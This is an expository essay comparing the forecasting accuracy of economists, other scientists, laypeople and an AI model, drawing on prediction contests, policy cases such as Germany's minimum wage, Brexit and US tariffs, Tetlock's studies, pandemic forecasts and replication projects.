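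Ministers usually choose advisers by other signs, which predicted accuracy poorly. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but experts in a study's own field were no more accurate than other forecasters. DellaVigna and Devin Pope had found the same in an earlier contest, which also compared academics from several disciplines. The platform's forecasters who reported more confidence were less accurate, so a minister who chose the most confident of them would do worse than one who chose at random. Vivalt explains that overconfident individuals drive this link between confidence and inaccuracy, which the platform can detect because it follows the same people across studies. In the Philadelphia Fed's survey, by contrast, forecasters were overconfident but still more accurate when they were certain.

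The average forecast is also more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. A minister who asks only one economist doesn't get that benefit. The platform's organisers report that averaging the forecasts of even a small group helps.

Experts sometimes underestimate effects. Nicholas Otis, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes a study in Sierra Leone where academics in rich countries underestimated the effects and local people overestimated them. But *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), which compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists with rules such as "the intervention has no effect", found that the scientists did no better than the rules and often did worse, largely because they expected too much from the interventions. This fits with the platform's results, because a forecaster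 can rank ten programmes correctly and still be less accurate than someone who predicts zero for all ten, if the true effects are tiny and the forecasts are all too big.

### What economists expected of the German public

The platform mixes economists with psychologists, students and others. A German study gives a clearer view of economists because it set economics professors and ordinary households the same task. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) first ran an experiment on 3,133 German adults in 2020, described in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*. They asked one group whether public spending on schools should rise. They told a second group that Germany already spent €7,300 a year per pupil before asking the same question. A third group could click a link to see the spending figure.

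They then described the experiment to 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other adults and asked what share of each group had favoured more spending. The households' answers below come from the roughly 1,000 people who got no extra help.

| Group in the experiment | Actual support | Economists' average prediction | Households' average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
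| Told the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Able to look the figure up | 72% | 53% | 40% |
| Effect of being told (points) | −18 | −16 | −6 |
| Effect of being able to look (points) | −5 | −12 | −7 |

The economists predicted every level of support much more accurately than the households did. But predicting what a policy will do means predicting differences, and on those the results were mixed. The economists were nearly exact about the effect of telling people the figure, while households expected a third of the true effect. The economists predicted that offering a link would cause more than twice the actual drop, and the households' average prediction was closer.

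Only 23 per cent of people offered the link clicked it. If those who clicked had reacted like the people who were given the information directly, support would have fallen by about 4 points, close to the actual 5. The economists' forecast of a 12-point fall would make sense if about three-quarters had clicked. They understood how information changes minds but seem to have overestimated how many people would click. Real programmes have the same problem whenever people have to apply.

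The households' errors began with their beliefs about spending. On average they thought Germany spent €4,684 per pupil, while the economists' average guess was €7,646. Households that gave reasoned explanations for their answers predicted 57 per cent support in the uninformed group, while those that followed their gut predicted 44 per cent. People qualified to enter university predicted 52 per cent, and others 44 per cent.

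Grewenig and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap. Offering one euro for a correct answer raised the households' prediction for the uninformed group from 47 to 50 per cent. Telling them that 78 per cent had favoured more spending in a similar survey the year before raised it only to 53 per cent, although 78 per cent was almost exactly the right answer. Their view of the policy effect also changed little, and they still expected the spending figure to lower support by only about 7 points.

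Specialists in education economics did no better than other economists, but only about ten of the 127 (8 per cent) had published in that field. The finding would be weak evidence on its own, but it matches the much larger platform data. The experiment measured survey answers, and economists who can predict opinions about school spending may not be able to predict how the spending affects pupils.

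### How predictable the effects of programmes are

An adviser should predict a policy's effect more accurately than a ministry could by assuming no effect or by using any other simple method, such as averaging past studies of similar programmes. Averaging works badly. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes a collection of 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, in which the typical result differed from the average of similar studies by almost 100 per cent. A ministry that expects a cash transfer to raise school enrolment by 5 points, because that is the average elsewhere, should not be surprised by zero or by 10.

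A newer method is to ask an AI model for the forecast. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of economics trials and asked them to predict the effects. She used only trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and switched off web search. The first three rows of the table cover 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The last row comes from the older collection of development studies, so it is only a rough comparison. Errors are in standard deviations.

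| Method | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| "No effect" every time | – | – | 0.040 |
| Average of similar past studies (older data) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The model's squared error was just over half that of the "no effect" rule. Its uncertainty estimates were also accurate. About 80 per cent of results fell within its 80 per cent ranges, and the ranges were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. On the human platform, by contrast, greater confidence went with larger errors. Vivalt's study has no human forecasts of the same trials, so it doesn't show whether economists would do worse than the model, or by how much. It does show that a trial's written plan contains much of the information needed to predict the outcome,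 so human advisers who only match the "no effect" rule are missing something they could have known.

Vivalt asks what economic research gains from studies that only modestly change what people already believed, if a model can forecast so many results.

### Germany's minimum wage

Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 an hour on 1 January 2015. About four million jobs had paid less than that, and many German economists expected heavy job losses. In 2014 Andreas Knabe, Ronnie Schöb and Marcel Thum estimated that the law would destroy between about 425,000 and 910,000 jobs. They got the higher figure by assuming that employers compete hard for workers and pay them what their work is worth, so a higher legal wage would make some workers cost more than they produce. They got the lower figure by assuming that many employers can pay workers less than their work is worth, and so could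 afford some increase. The research institutes that write the government's joint forecast expected a loss of about 200,000 jobs in 2015.

Employment kept growing and unemployment kept falling in 2015, but the economy was doing well and might have added even more jobs without the minimum wage. No part of Germany was exempt from the law, so researchers instead compared rich areas such as Munich, where few people had earned less than €8.50, with parts of the east where the law affected many more workers. If the law destroyed jobs, employment in the low-wage areas should have grown more slowly than their earlier trends implied.

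Marco Caliendo and colleagues made this comparison and estimated a loss of about 140,000 jobs, mostly "mini-jobs", which are low-paid part-time posts with reduced taxes. Mario Bossler and Hans-Dieter Gerner compared firms that had to raise pay with firms that did not, and estimated a loss of tens of thousands of jobs. Christian Dustmann and colleagues used data on both regions and individual workers, and found higher pay and no loss of employment. They also found that some low-paid workers had moved to better-paying firms.

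The prediction of 910,000 was therefore at least six times too high, and even the bottom of that range was about three times too high. The institutes' prediction of 200,000 was fairly close to Caliendo's estimate but far from Dustmann's. Hanson had cited the minimum wage as something economists know and the public refuses to accept. In Germany, the direction of its effect is still disputed, and those who predicted the largest losses were clearly wrong about the size.

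Comparing regions would miss job losses that the law caused everywhere, for example by making customers spend a little less or firms hire a little more slowly, because employment would then fall in Munich too. Such effects would have to be very large for the prediction of 910,000 lost jobs to be right. Some employers also ignored the law or cut hours, so the policy Germany got was somewhat weaker than the one economists had modelled.

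### The vote to leave the European Union

In April 2016, two months before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the British Treasury estimated that output would be 6.2 per cent lower after 15 years if Britain left with a negotiated trade deal like Canada's than if it stayed. In May it predicted that a vote to leave would cause an immediate recession. After two years, output would be 3.6 per cent lower than if Britain had voted to stay, and about 520,000 more people would be out of work. In a worse scenario, output would be 6 per cent lower.

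The Treasury was wrong to predict a recession after the Brexit vote, but right that the vote would reduce output. Many people took the absence of a recession and the fall in unemployment as proof that economists had been wrong about Brexit. The output prediction was about the effect of a policy, though, so testing it requires a comparison with a Britain that voted to stay. Benjamin Born and colleagues estimated that Britain's output using the mix of other rich countries whose combined output had moved most like Britain's before the vote. By the end of 2018 Britain was 1.7 to 2.5 per cent behind this "doppelgänger", which means the Treasury had overstated the loss by somewhere between 40 and 110 per cent.

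The Treasury's assumptions explain some of the overstatement. It assumed that Britain would start the formal process of leaving straight away, but Britain waited until March 2017. It also left out any attempt by the Bank of England to soften the blow, and the Bank cut interest rates in August 2016. Forecasts that leave out such responses are likely to be too pessimistic.

The long-run prediction has held up better, and may have been too optimistic. Britain eventually signed roughly the kind of trade deal the Treasury had assumed. If Bloom and colleagues are right that the loss had reached 6 to 8 per cent by 2025, the whole loss the Treasury predicted over 15 years arrived in under ten. Jessop's objection and the comparison between British firms both point to a smaller loss. The pro-Brexit economists led by Patrick Minford had predicted a gain of about 4 per cent, assuming Britain would abolish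 its tariffs on all countries. It did not, so their prediction remains untested as stated, but none of the main estimates of what happened shows a gain of that size.

### American tariffs

In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs of 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, and later imposed tariffs on much of what America buys from China. That month two economists at a trade consultancy, Joseph Francois and Laura Baughman, estimated that the metal tariffs would create about 33,000 jobs in metal production and destroy about 179,000 elsewhere, mostly at firms that use steel or depend on their customers. The White House adviser Peter Navarro, also an economist, said he did not believe any country would retaliate, but China, the EU, Canada and Mexico all did.

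Researchers could test the effects in more detail than for Brexit because the tariffs applied to only some products. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein compared the prices of taxed and untaxed imports month by month. Foreign sellers hardly lowered their prices in 2018, so American buyers paid almost the full cost of the tariffs, contrary to the president's claim that foreigners were paying. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues found the same. Economists had been right that Americans would pay but, if anything, had expected foreigners to pay more than they did. In standard theory, a country as large as the United States can push down the price of what it buys. Foreign steelmakers did lower their prices later.

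The effect on jobs was smaller than the consultancy predicted. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce of the Federal Reserve compared industries that were more and less exposed to the tariffs. They found that protection slightly raised manufacturing employment, but more expensive materials and foreign retaliation reduced it by more. David Autor and colleagues compared local areas and found that the tariffs did not raise employment, while retaliation clearly reduced it, mainly in farming. Both studies support the prediction that jobs would be lost, but they cannot confirm a national total such as 146,000, because comparing industries or places only shows which did worse than others. Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimated that the net cost to the whole economy was about 0.04 per cent of GDP, because gains to protected producers and the Treasury offset most of the loss to buyers from higher prices.

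Such comparisons can go wrong when a tariff also raises the price of the untaxed product. Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot found that washing machine prices rose by about 12 per cent after a separate tariff in early 2018. Dryers, which had no tariff, rose in price by a similar amount, because shops sell the two as a pair. Comparing washers with dryers would therefore have suggested that the tariff had no effect on washer prices.

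In April 2025 Trump announced much higher tariffs on imports from almost every country. The Budget Lab at Yale estimated that all that year's tariffs together would raise consumer prices by 2.3 per cent. The IMF cut its forecast for American growth in 2025 from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent, and JPMorgan's economists put the chance of a recession at 60 per cent. The United States did not enter a recession in 2025, and inflation ended the year below 3 per cent.

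These predictions were about tariffs that mostly never took effect. Trump suspended many of them within a week, then made deals and exemptions. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman found that the rate importers actually paid was about half the announced one. Halving the Budget Lab's figure accordingly gives a little over 1 per cent. Alberto Cavallo and colleagues compared prices at large American retailers with their trends before the tariffs, and estimated that by autumn 2025 the tariffs had added about 0.7 percentage points to consumer prices. The effect was still smaller than predicted, at least at first, because shops passed on the cost slowly and took some of it out of profits. Economists predicted more accurately who would pay. Amiti and colleagues at the New York Fed found that Americans bore nearly 90 per cent of the cost in 2025, much as in 2018. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck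 down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, and the administration turned to other laws to replace them. It will be hard to say what the policy of April 2025 would have done, because it was never in force for long.

### Small experiments and famous failures

In all three cases the most alarming short-run predictions were too large, just as the platform's forecasters expected too much from programmes. Neither set of cases is a fair sample, so we can't conclude from them that economists exaggerate the effects of policies by some standard amount.

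Experiments suit small, measurable changes. Researchers have used the Social Science Prediction Platform to ask for predictions about laptop repairs in four cities, water-saving messages in Andalusia and a choice between $15 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $100. A few questions are closer to a finance ministry's work, such as who gains when Papua New Guinea stops taxing food. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with for her AI forecasts, 37 used some form of randomisation. The other two examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid.

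Forecasters are also scored on only a selected subset of questions. Vivalt's method drew 14,103 questions from the plans for those trials. Only 5,307 could be matched to a reported number, and 1,459 passed the final checks. Researchers may change what they measure or leave out dull results, and forecasts of those missing results are never scored.

Places also volunteer for trials. A paper by Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Gelman (2015) discussed in *The connection between varying treatment effects and the well-known optimism of published research*, found that the sites which join trials differ from others in ways linked to the size of the effect. An economist who correctly predicts a trial in an eager city may be too hopeful about the same programme nationwide. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, show how much this could matter.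 They used American tax records to estimate what people on job-training programmes would have earned without them, and checked the method against 37 randomised trials. Its errors were about as small as those of the trials themselves. When they applied it to places and years that had no trial, the gains in earnings varied widely even within a single programme. (Chetty also leads an organisation that invests in training programmes using these methods.)

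Economists' accuracy in predicting trial results probably overstates how well they would predict the effects of national policies, which bring further difficulties that trials are designed to remove. Participants in a trial get the programme described in the plan. But a tariff or a departure from the EU changes while economists are still predicting its effects, and central banks, foreign governments and shops all respond to it.

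The famous cases, by contrast, probably make economists look less reliable than they are. People remember that economists predicted disaster from the German minimum wage and that the Treasury predicted a recession, because neither happened. Few people remember a cigarette tax that cut smoking about as much as economists had expected.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the cases before anyone knows how they will turn out. The Agency Fund, a charity, is doing this for trials with its *Prediction Tournament*. In the contest, which opens in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for the pilot, computer models will forecast results from the trials' published plans. A finance ministry could do something similar by recording its economists' numerical predictions for every reform it considers, along with the comparison it will use to check them. For the 2015 minimum wage, that would have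 meant deciding in 2014 which low-wage and high-wage regions to compare.

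## Economists and other scientists compared on accuracy

Researchers have rarely given economists and other scientists the same questions. The best-known studies that compare experts' accuracy concern a typing task, world politics and social trends during the pandemic, and none of them compares economists with physicists or chemists.

### Predicting how hard people will work

DellaVigna and Pope ran the contest that compares disciplines most directly, described in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016). In 2015 they paid 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The task had 18 versions, whose instructions differed by about a paragraph. In one, people earned 10 cents for every 100 points. Other versions delayed the payment, gave it to charity, or offered no money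 but compared people with their peers.

DellaVigna and Pope then told a group of academics the average score in three of the versions and asked them to predict the other 15. The 208 people who made complete forecasts included behavioural economists (who study how psychology affects economic choices), other economists and psychologists. These groups differed little in accuracy. Behavioural economists did not clearly beat other economists, and there was only weak evidence that they beat psychologists. DellaVigna and Pope had suspected that psychologists would struggle because the task called for numerical forecasts.

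Other credentials didn't help either. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. The least-cited third of the academics did best, although the academics had expected their highly cited colleagues to be more accurate. People who had published on a treatment's topic predicted its results no better than people who hadn't.

The number of people asked mattered much more than their discipline. The typical academic missed a treatment's score by 169 points, or about 8 per cent, but the average of all 208 forecasts missed by only 94 points and beat 96 per cent of the individuals. On any one treatment, about 37 per cent of individuals did better than the average, but they were different people each time. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics cut the error to 114 points. On this evidence, a minister would gain far more by asking five academics instead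 of one than by choosing the right discipline.

DellaVigna and Pope also put the questions to undergraduates, business students and online workers. These groups were worse than the academics at predicting scores, but about as good at ranking the treatments. The correlation between predicted and actual order was 0.95 for the online workers' average forecast, compared with 0.83 for the academics'. The online workers' main mistake was to expect too little effort in general. A quarter of them set their forecasts at least 200 points too low on average, which makes the predicted scores wrong but doesn't change the order. So a tax office choosing which of several reminder letters to send might do as well with a panel of online workers as with professors, but would do better with the professors if it needed to know how much money the letter will bring in.

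The finding that field didn't matter rests on a narrow range of experts. DellaVigna and Pope drew them largely from conferences on behavioural economics and decision-making, where economists and psychologists read each other's work, and invited only people who had some connection to at least one of them. The blog post *SSC Journal Club* (2016) points out that the experiment belonged equally to economics and psychology, and calls it unfortunate that no geologists or political scientists took part. The experts also included few of the macroeconomists and trade economists who advise finance ministries.

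Forecasters who beat other people don't necessarily beat a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* compares the same forecasts with a rule that draws straight lines between the three scores the academics had already seen. The rule assumes that people respond only to the money they expect to earn. The average squared error was almost the same for individual academics (49,884) and the rule (49,865). A version of the rule that assumes people work as hard for charity as for themselves had an error of 34,639, although that lead could be due to chance. The academics overestimated psychological effects. They thought that paying people two weeks later would reduce effort by 71 points, but it reduced effort by 25.

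That comparison uses each academic's individual forecasts, as a minister with one adviser would. The academics' average forecast probably beats both versions of the rule. The squared errors imply that the rule typically missed by around 190 to 220 points, and the average forecast missed by more than 200 on only one treatment.

Other behavioural scientists did worse against simple rules. Consultants from behavioural science firms predicted that a set of 53 schemes to encourage exercise would add 2.5 gym visits a week, but the schemes added about one visit every six weeks. Psychologists who guessed whether 44 published findings in their own field would replicate had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50 per cent" every time. These results do not show that economists are better forecasters than psychologists, because the tasks were different and the academics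 in the typing contest had three real results to work from.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock's study *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered questions much closer to those governments ask. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, both inside and outside their specialities.

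Most questions offered three possible outcomes, and the experts gave each a probability. A typical question asked whether a country's growth would be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with a "chimp" strategy, which gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and with simple statistical rules. The experts were barely more accurate than the chimp strategy. They were less accurate than a rule that recent trends would continue, and much less accurate than more elaborate statistical models.

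Tetlock found almost no difference in accuracy between economists, political scientists, historians and journalists. Experience didn't matter either, and people were no more accurate about their own speciality than about other subjects. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his book, knowing a subject raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

Accuracy did vary with how people thought. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and others foxes, who know many things and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better on both calibration and discrimination, though they didn't beat the simple rules either. They were also more willing to change their minds. When a result surprised them, foxes shifted their opinions by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability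 theory required, given what they had said before, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent.

Foxes also made mistakes, because they could imagine too many possibilities. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and for foxes it was 2.09. A ministry that asks open-minded advisers to work through many scenarios may get worse forecasts than it started with.

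The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs made large errors, but in different directions because they held different ideologies, so averaging helped cancel the errors out. It wouldn't do so for hedgehogs who all believed in the same big idea. Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest averaging the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog.

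Tetlock argued that the media prefer hedgehogs because bold, combative experts make better television than those who add many caveats. Ministers with the same preference will tend to hear from these less accurate advisers.

### Objections to Tetlock's study

Bryan Caplan, the George Mason economist who complained that the public defies economists, admires Tetlock's book but thinks it underrates experts. *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* argues that the questions were too hard for experts and that the answer format made random guessing more accurate. Tetlock deliberately left out questions that specialists would find "dumb", on which they would have done far better than random guessing. He also grouped the possible answers into three sensible ranges, which ruled out absurd guesses such as growth of a million per cent.

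In *Tackling Tetlock*, published on Econlib, Caplan argues that a test that excludes the questions a profession agrees on can show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not that their core findings are wrong. Economists might be very bad at predicting next year's growth and still be right that rent control leads to shortages.

The difficulty of Tetlock's questions is a good explanation of why the experts only just beat random guessing. It doesn't explain why they did worse than a rule that recent trends would continue, since the rule was tested on the same questions. It is also a weaker defence of advisers than of professors, because ministers mostly need forecasts when the answer isn't obvious, so Tetlock's questions are fairly close to the ones they ask.

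Caplan also complains that readers take Tetlock's book as a victory for the common man. Tetlock's only major comparison with laypeople used Berkeley psychology undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing. But well-informed people outside a field did about as well as its specialists. The evidence therefore supports listening to people who follow a subject, whether or not they have a doctorate in it.

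In a symposium on the book in the journal Critical Review, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) was surprised that anyone had expected experts to forecast well. He wrote that an expert knows an unusual number of facts about a subject, which is different from having a reliable way to turn them into predictions. Another contributor argued that experts have plenty of useful information about policy, and that the problem is politicians who seize on the most extreme opinions and ignore what most experts agree on.

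Bueno de Mesquita's distinction between knowing facts and making predictions is useful to governments, but it concedes a lot. An economist who knows which firms pay a tax, and how they have avoided earlier ones, can save a minister from a mistake without forecasting anything. But a recommendation to raise the tax depends on predicting how those firms will respond. Knowing more facts should help with that prediction, but Tetlock's results suggest that extra knowledge doesn't help much beyond a fairly low level.

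Tetlock answered the symposium in the same issue. In the book, he had already addressed several of the hedgehogs' excuses. Some said their predictions had nearly come true, or that they had made "the right mistake" by warning of a danger that never arrived. He adjusted the scoring to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still scored worse. When the economist John Cochrane defended them a year later, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that each of Cochrane's arguments had already been considered in the book or the symposium.

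Tetlock is closer to Caplan on whether to heed experts than many readers assume. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that using his book as a reason to ignore experts on the consequences of Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

Later claims that talented amateurs far outperform professionals have also weakened. Newspapers reported that the best amateurs in an American forecasting tournament had beaten intelligence analysts by 30 per cent. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review by the forecasting researchers Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traced the figure to an unpublished study that had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were combined by similar methods, the amateurs' lead fell to about 10 per cent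 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Social scientists in the pandemic

Tetlock's experts judged one-off events. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked researchers to predict trends in subjects they study. In spring 2020, 86 teams received about three years of monthly American data and forecast up to 12 series for the following year. The series included life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, political polarisation and several measures of racial and gender bias. A second round that November attracted 120 teams, who had six more months of data.

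The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three crude rules: predict the historical average, extend the recent trend in a straight line, or let the series drift at random from its latest value. In the first round, the scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 series. In the second, they did so on five, but their forecasts of polarisation were much worse than the straight line. They also did no better than the average forecast of 802 members of the public on eight series, and there was strong evidence that they did better on only one of the other four, life satisfaction.

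Knowing the subject helped a little, unlike in the typing contest. Teams were more accurate if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Complicated statistical models did worse than simple ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. About four in ten forecasts used theory or intuition without a statistical model of the data. In the first round, these forecasts were not significantly more accurate than the public's guesses, but forecasts built on past data were.

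The analysis of what made teams accurate separates social scientists from data scientists, but not economists from psychologists or sociologists. None of the 12 series was economic either, so the tournament doesn't show how well economists would have forecast in their own field. As an indirect comparison, the Bank of England's inflation forecasts beat a "no change" rule even after 2018, whereas the social scientists in the tournament mostly failed to beat rules of that kind. But the Bank's staff forecast inflation four times a year with the support of a department, while many of the teams were new to the task. I think the Bank's advantage comes as much from practice as from economics, partly because teams with tournament experience also did better.

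The organisers suggest several reasons for the poor results. Social scientists usually train to explain behaviour, often through controlled experiments on individuals, and few learn to forecast how a whole society will change. The first year of a pandemic was also an unusually hard time to start forecasting. In a second paper, summarised in The Living Library's *The limits of expert judgment*, the same group again found that experts were generally no more accurate than the public.

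### Epidemiologists and the public

Natural and medical scientists have had their forecasts checked less often than economists have. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) checked some in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic*, using a survey from April 2020. They put four questions to 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and to 2,086 members of the public. For each question, people gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer.

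| Question (to the end of 2020) | Outcome | Experts' median estimate | Public's median estimate | Experts whose range was right | Public whose range was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Britain | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in Britain | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, Britain | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

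The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, and they stayed ahead when the comparison included only the most numerate quarter of the public. This is a much clearer win for expertise than in the contests among social scientists. But the experts expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred, and their ranges were far too narrow. (Only the death toll is a direct count. The other three outcomes are themselves estimates.)

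The pandemic experts' overprecision looks a lot like that of economists. On average, 44 per cent of their ranges contained the answer, when 75 per cent should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, they would be about twice as large as the experts had allowed for. The Philadelphia Fed's forecasters were about as overconfident when looking one to two years ahead, but not when looking less than nine months ahead, as the pandemic experts did. However, the pandemic experts were forecasting a new virus, without the many years of experience that economists had with inflation.

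Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so they were not necessarily the people advising the government. But published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were no better. A review that Recchia and colleagues cite found that only 37 per cent of those forecasts came within 50 per cent of the actual number of deaths.

Practice at forecasting seems to help even disease experts make better predictions. IFP describes a project with 217 questions about infectious diseases, in which experienced forecasters did 3 per cent better than the average expert. People who were both experts and experienced forecasters did best.

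### What weather and climate forecasters have

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts whose confidence matches their accuracy. American forecasters have given the public probabilities of rain since 1965, and in the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that these were already well calibrated. Peter Bauer and colleagues calculated in 2015 that forecasts had improved by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years before.

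Rain forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Someone who forecasts rain daily gets as many results in six weeks as an economist who forecasts annual growth gets in a forty-year career. Recessions are rarer still. In the international data that An and colleagues collected, a country had one about every eight or nine years, so an economist may see only four or five before retiring. It would take much longer than a career for economists to discover that recessions they give a 30 per cent chance actually happen 15 per cent of the time.

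Meteorologists also work with physical laws that don't change from year to year, and their forecasts don't alter a storm's course. Economists' equations describe people, who may respond to a forecast, for example by borrowing less when they hear that a recession is coming.

Like economists, climate scientists get feedback slowly, but they can base their projections on physical laws. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 when they corrected for errors in the assumed levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection overestimated the warming by about 50%, mainly because he assumed too much methane and too many of the refrigerant gases that governments later restricted.

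A climate projection of this kind resembles a policy prediction, because it estimates how temperature will change if emissions follow a certain path. Hansen was wrong about the path of emissions but much closer on their effect on temperature. The Bank of England's similar correction for energy prices was less successful, because it did not explain why inflation persisted.

Even scientists who study physical laws can't always predict events. Seismologists understand a good deal about why earthquakes happen but can't say when the next large one will strike. Governments still listen to them, because knowing which ground is likely to shake, and how hard, is enough to write a building code. Some economic advice is useful in the same way. An economist who can't predict a banking crisis may still know that banks with more capital are more likely to survive one.

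### How often published findings hold up

Advisers rely on published research as well as their own judgement, so the accuracy of that research also matters. One way to check it is replication, or repeating a study, usually with new data, to see whether it gets the same result. Most replication projects count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Statistically significant means that a result so large would be unlikely if there were no effect.

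Psychologists were the first to repeat published studies on a large scale. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) reports that 97 per cent of the original studies found significant effects but only 36 per cent of the replications did, and that the effects in the replications were about half as large. Colin Camerer and colleagues then repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two top economics journals, and 11 of the replications succeeded. In 2018 they repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of the replications succeeded.

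Biomedical researchers have also had trouble reproducing published results. In 2012 scientists from the drug company Amgen reported that they had confirmed only 6 of 53 landmark studies, most of them on cancer. A later project set out to repeat 193 experiments in cancer biology but managed only 50, often because the original papers left out essential details. In 2025 a large group of Brazilian laboratories published its attempts to repeat biomedical experiments done in Brazil.

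| Project | What the researchers repeated | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments | 61% |
| Social science in Nature and Science, 2018 | 21 experiments | 62% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments | 46% of effects passed more tests than they failed |
| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 47 experiments | 15–45%, depending on the test |
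| Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 | 274 claims | 55% |

The 2026 project gives the best comparison between economics and neighbouring fields because it covered them all at once. Its teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, and 151 held up. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates were similar across economics, psychology, education, business, sociology and political science. The lead that economists seemed to have over psychologists in the earlier projects has therefore mostly disappeared.

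"Similar" success rates could still differ by a fairly large amount. If the 274 claims were divided evenly among six fields, each would have about 45, and its success rate would be uncertain by around 14 percentage points either way. The 2016 economics figure is even less certain because it is based on only 18 experiments, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

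Two fields with equally careful researchers can have very different replication rates if one tests riskier hypotheses. Suppose that studies in both fields detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time and, when there is no effect, report one 5 per cent of the time. If half of the hypotheses tested in the first field are true, about 94 per cent of its significant findings will be real. If only a tenth are true in the second, the figure will be 64 per cent. If replications are as good at detecting effects as the original studies, about 75 per cent will succeed in the first field and 52 per cent in the second.

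The projects also chose their studies differently. The 2015 project covered psychology papers from a single year, while the 2016 project covered only laboratory experiments in economics, a small and unusually well-controlled part of the subject. The later projects tended to use larger samples, which make it easier to detect real effects that are smaller than first reported.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined, so the same data can look discouraging or fairly encouraging. The 2026 project used 13 different tests. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) simulated studies of the same sizes and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to show whether the replication succeeded. When the analysis combined each pair of studies and corrected for the bias towards publishing positive results, between 59 and 81 per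 cent showed an effect.

A single replication rate for a whole field also hides the difference between strong and weak evidence. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) uses the three early projects to estimate how many findings that only just reach significance have less than a 5 per cent chance of replicating. The share is 20 per cent in experimental economics, 30 per cent in psychology and 77 per cent among the social science experiments, although the last group had the highest overall success rate, at 62 per cent. An official reading a single study would therefore do well to consider the strength of its evidence before its field. These estimates rest on few studies, particularly in economics and social science.

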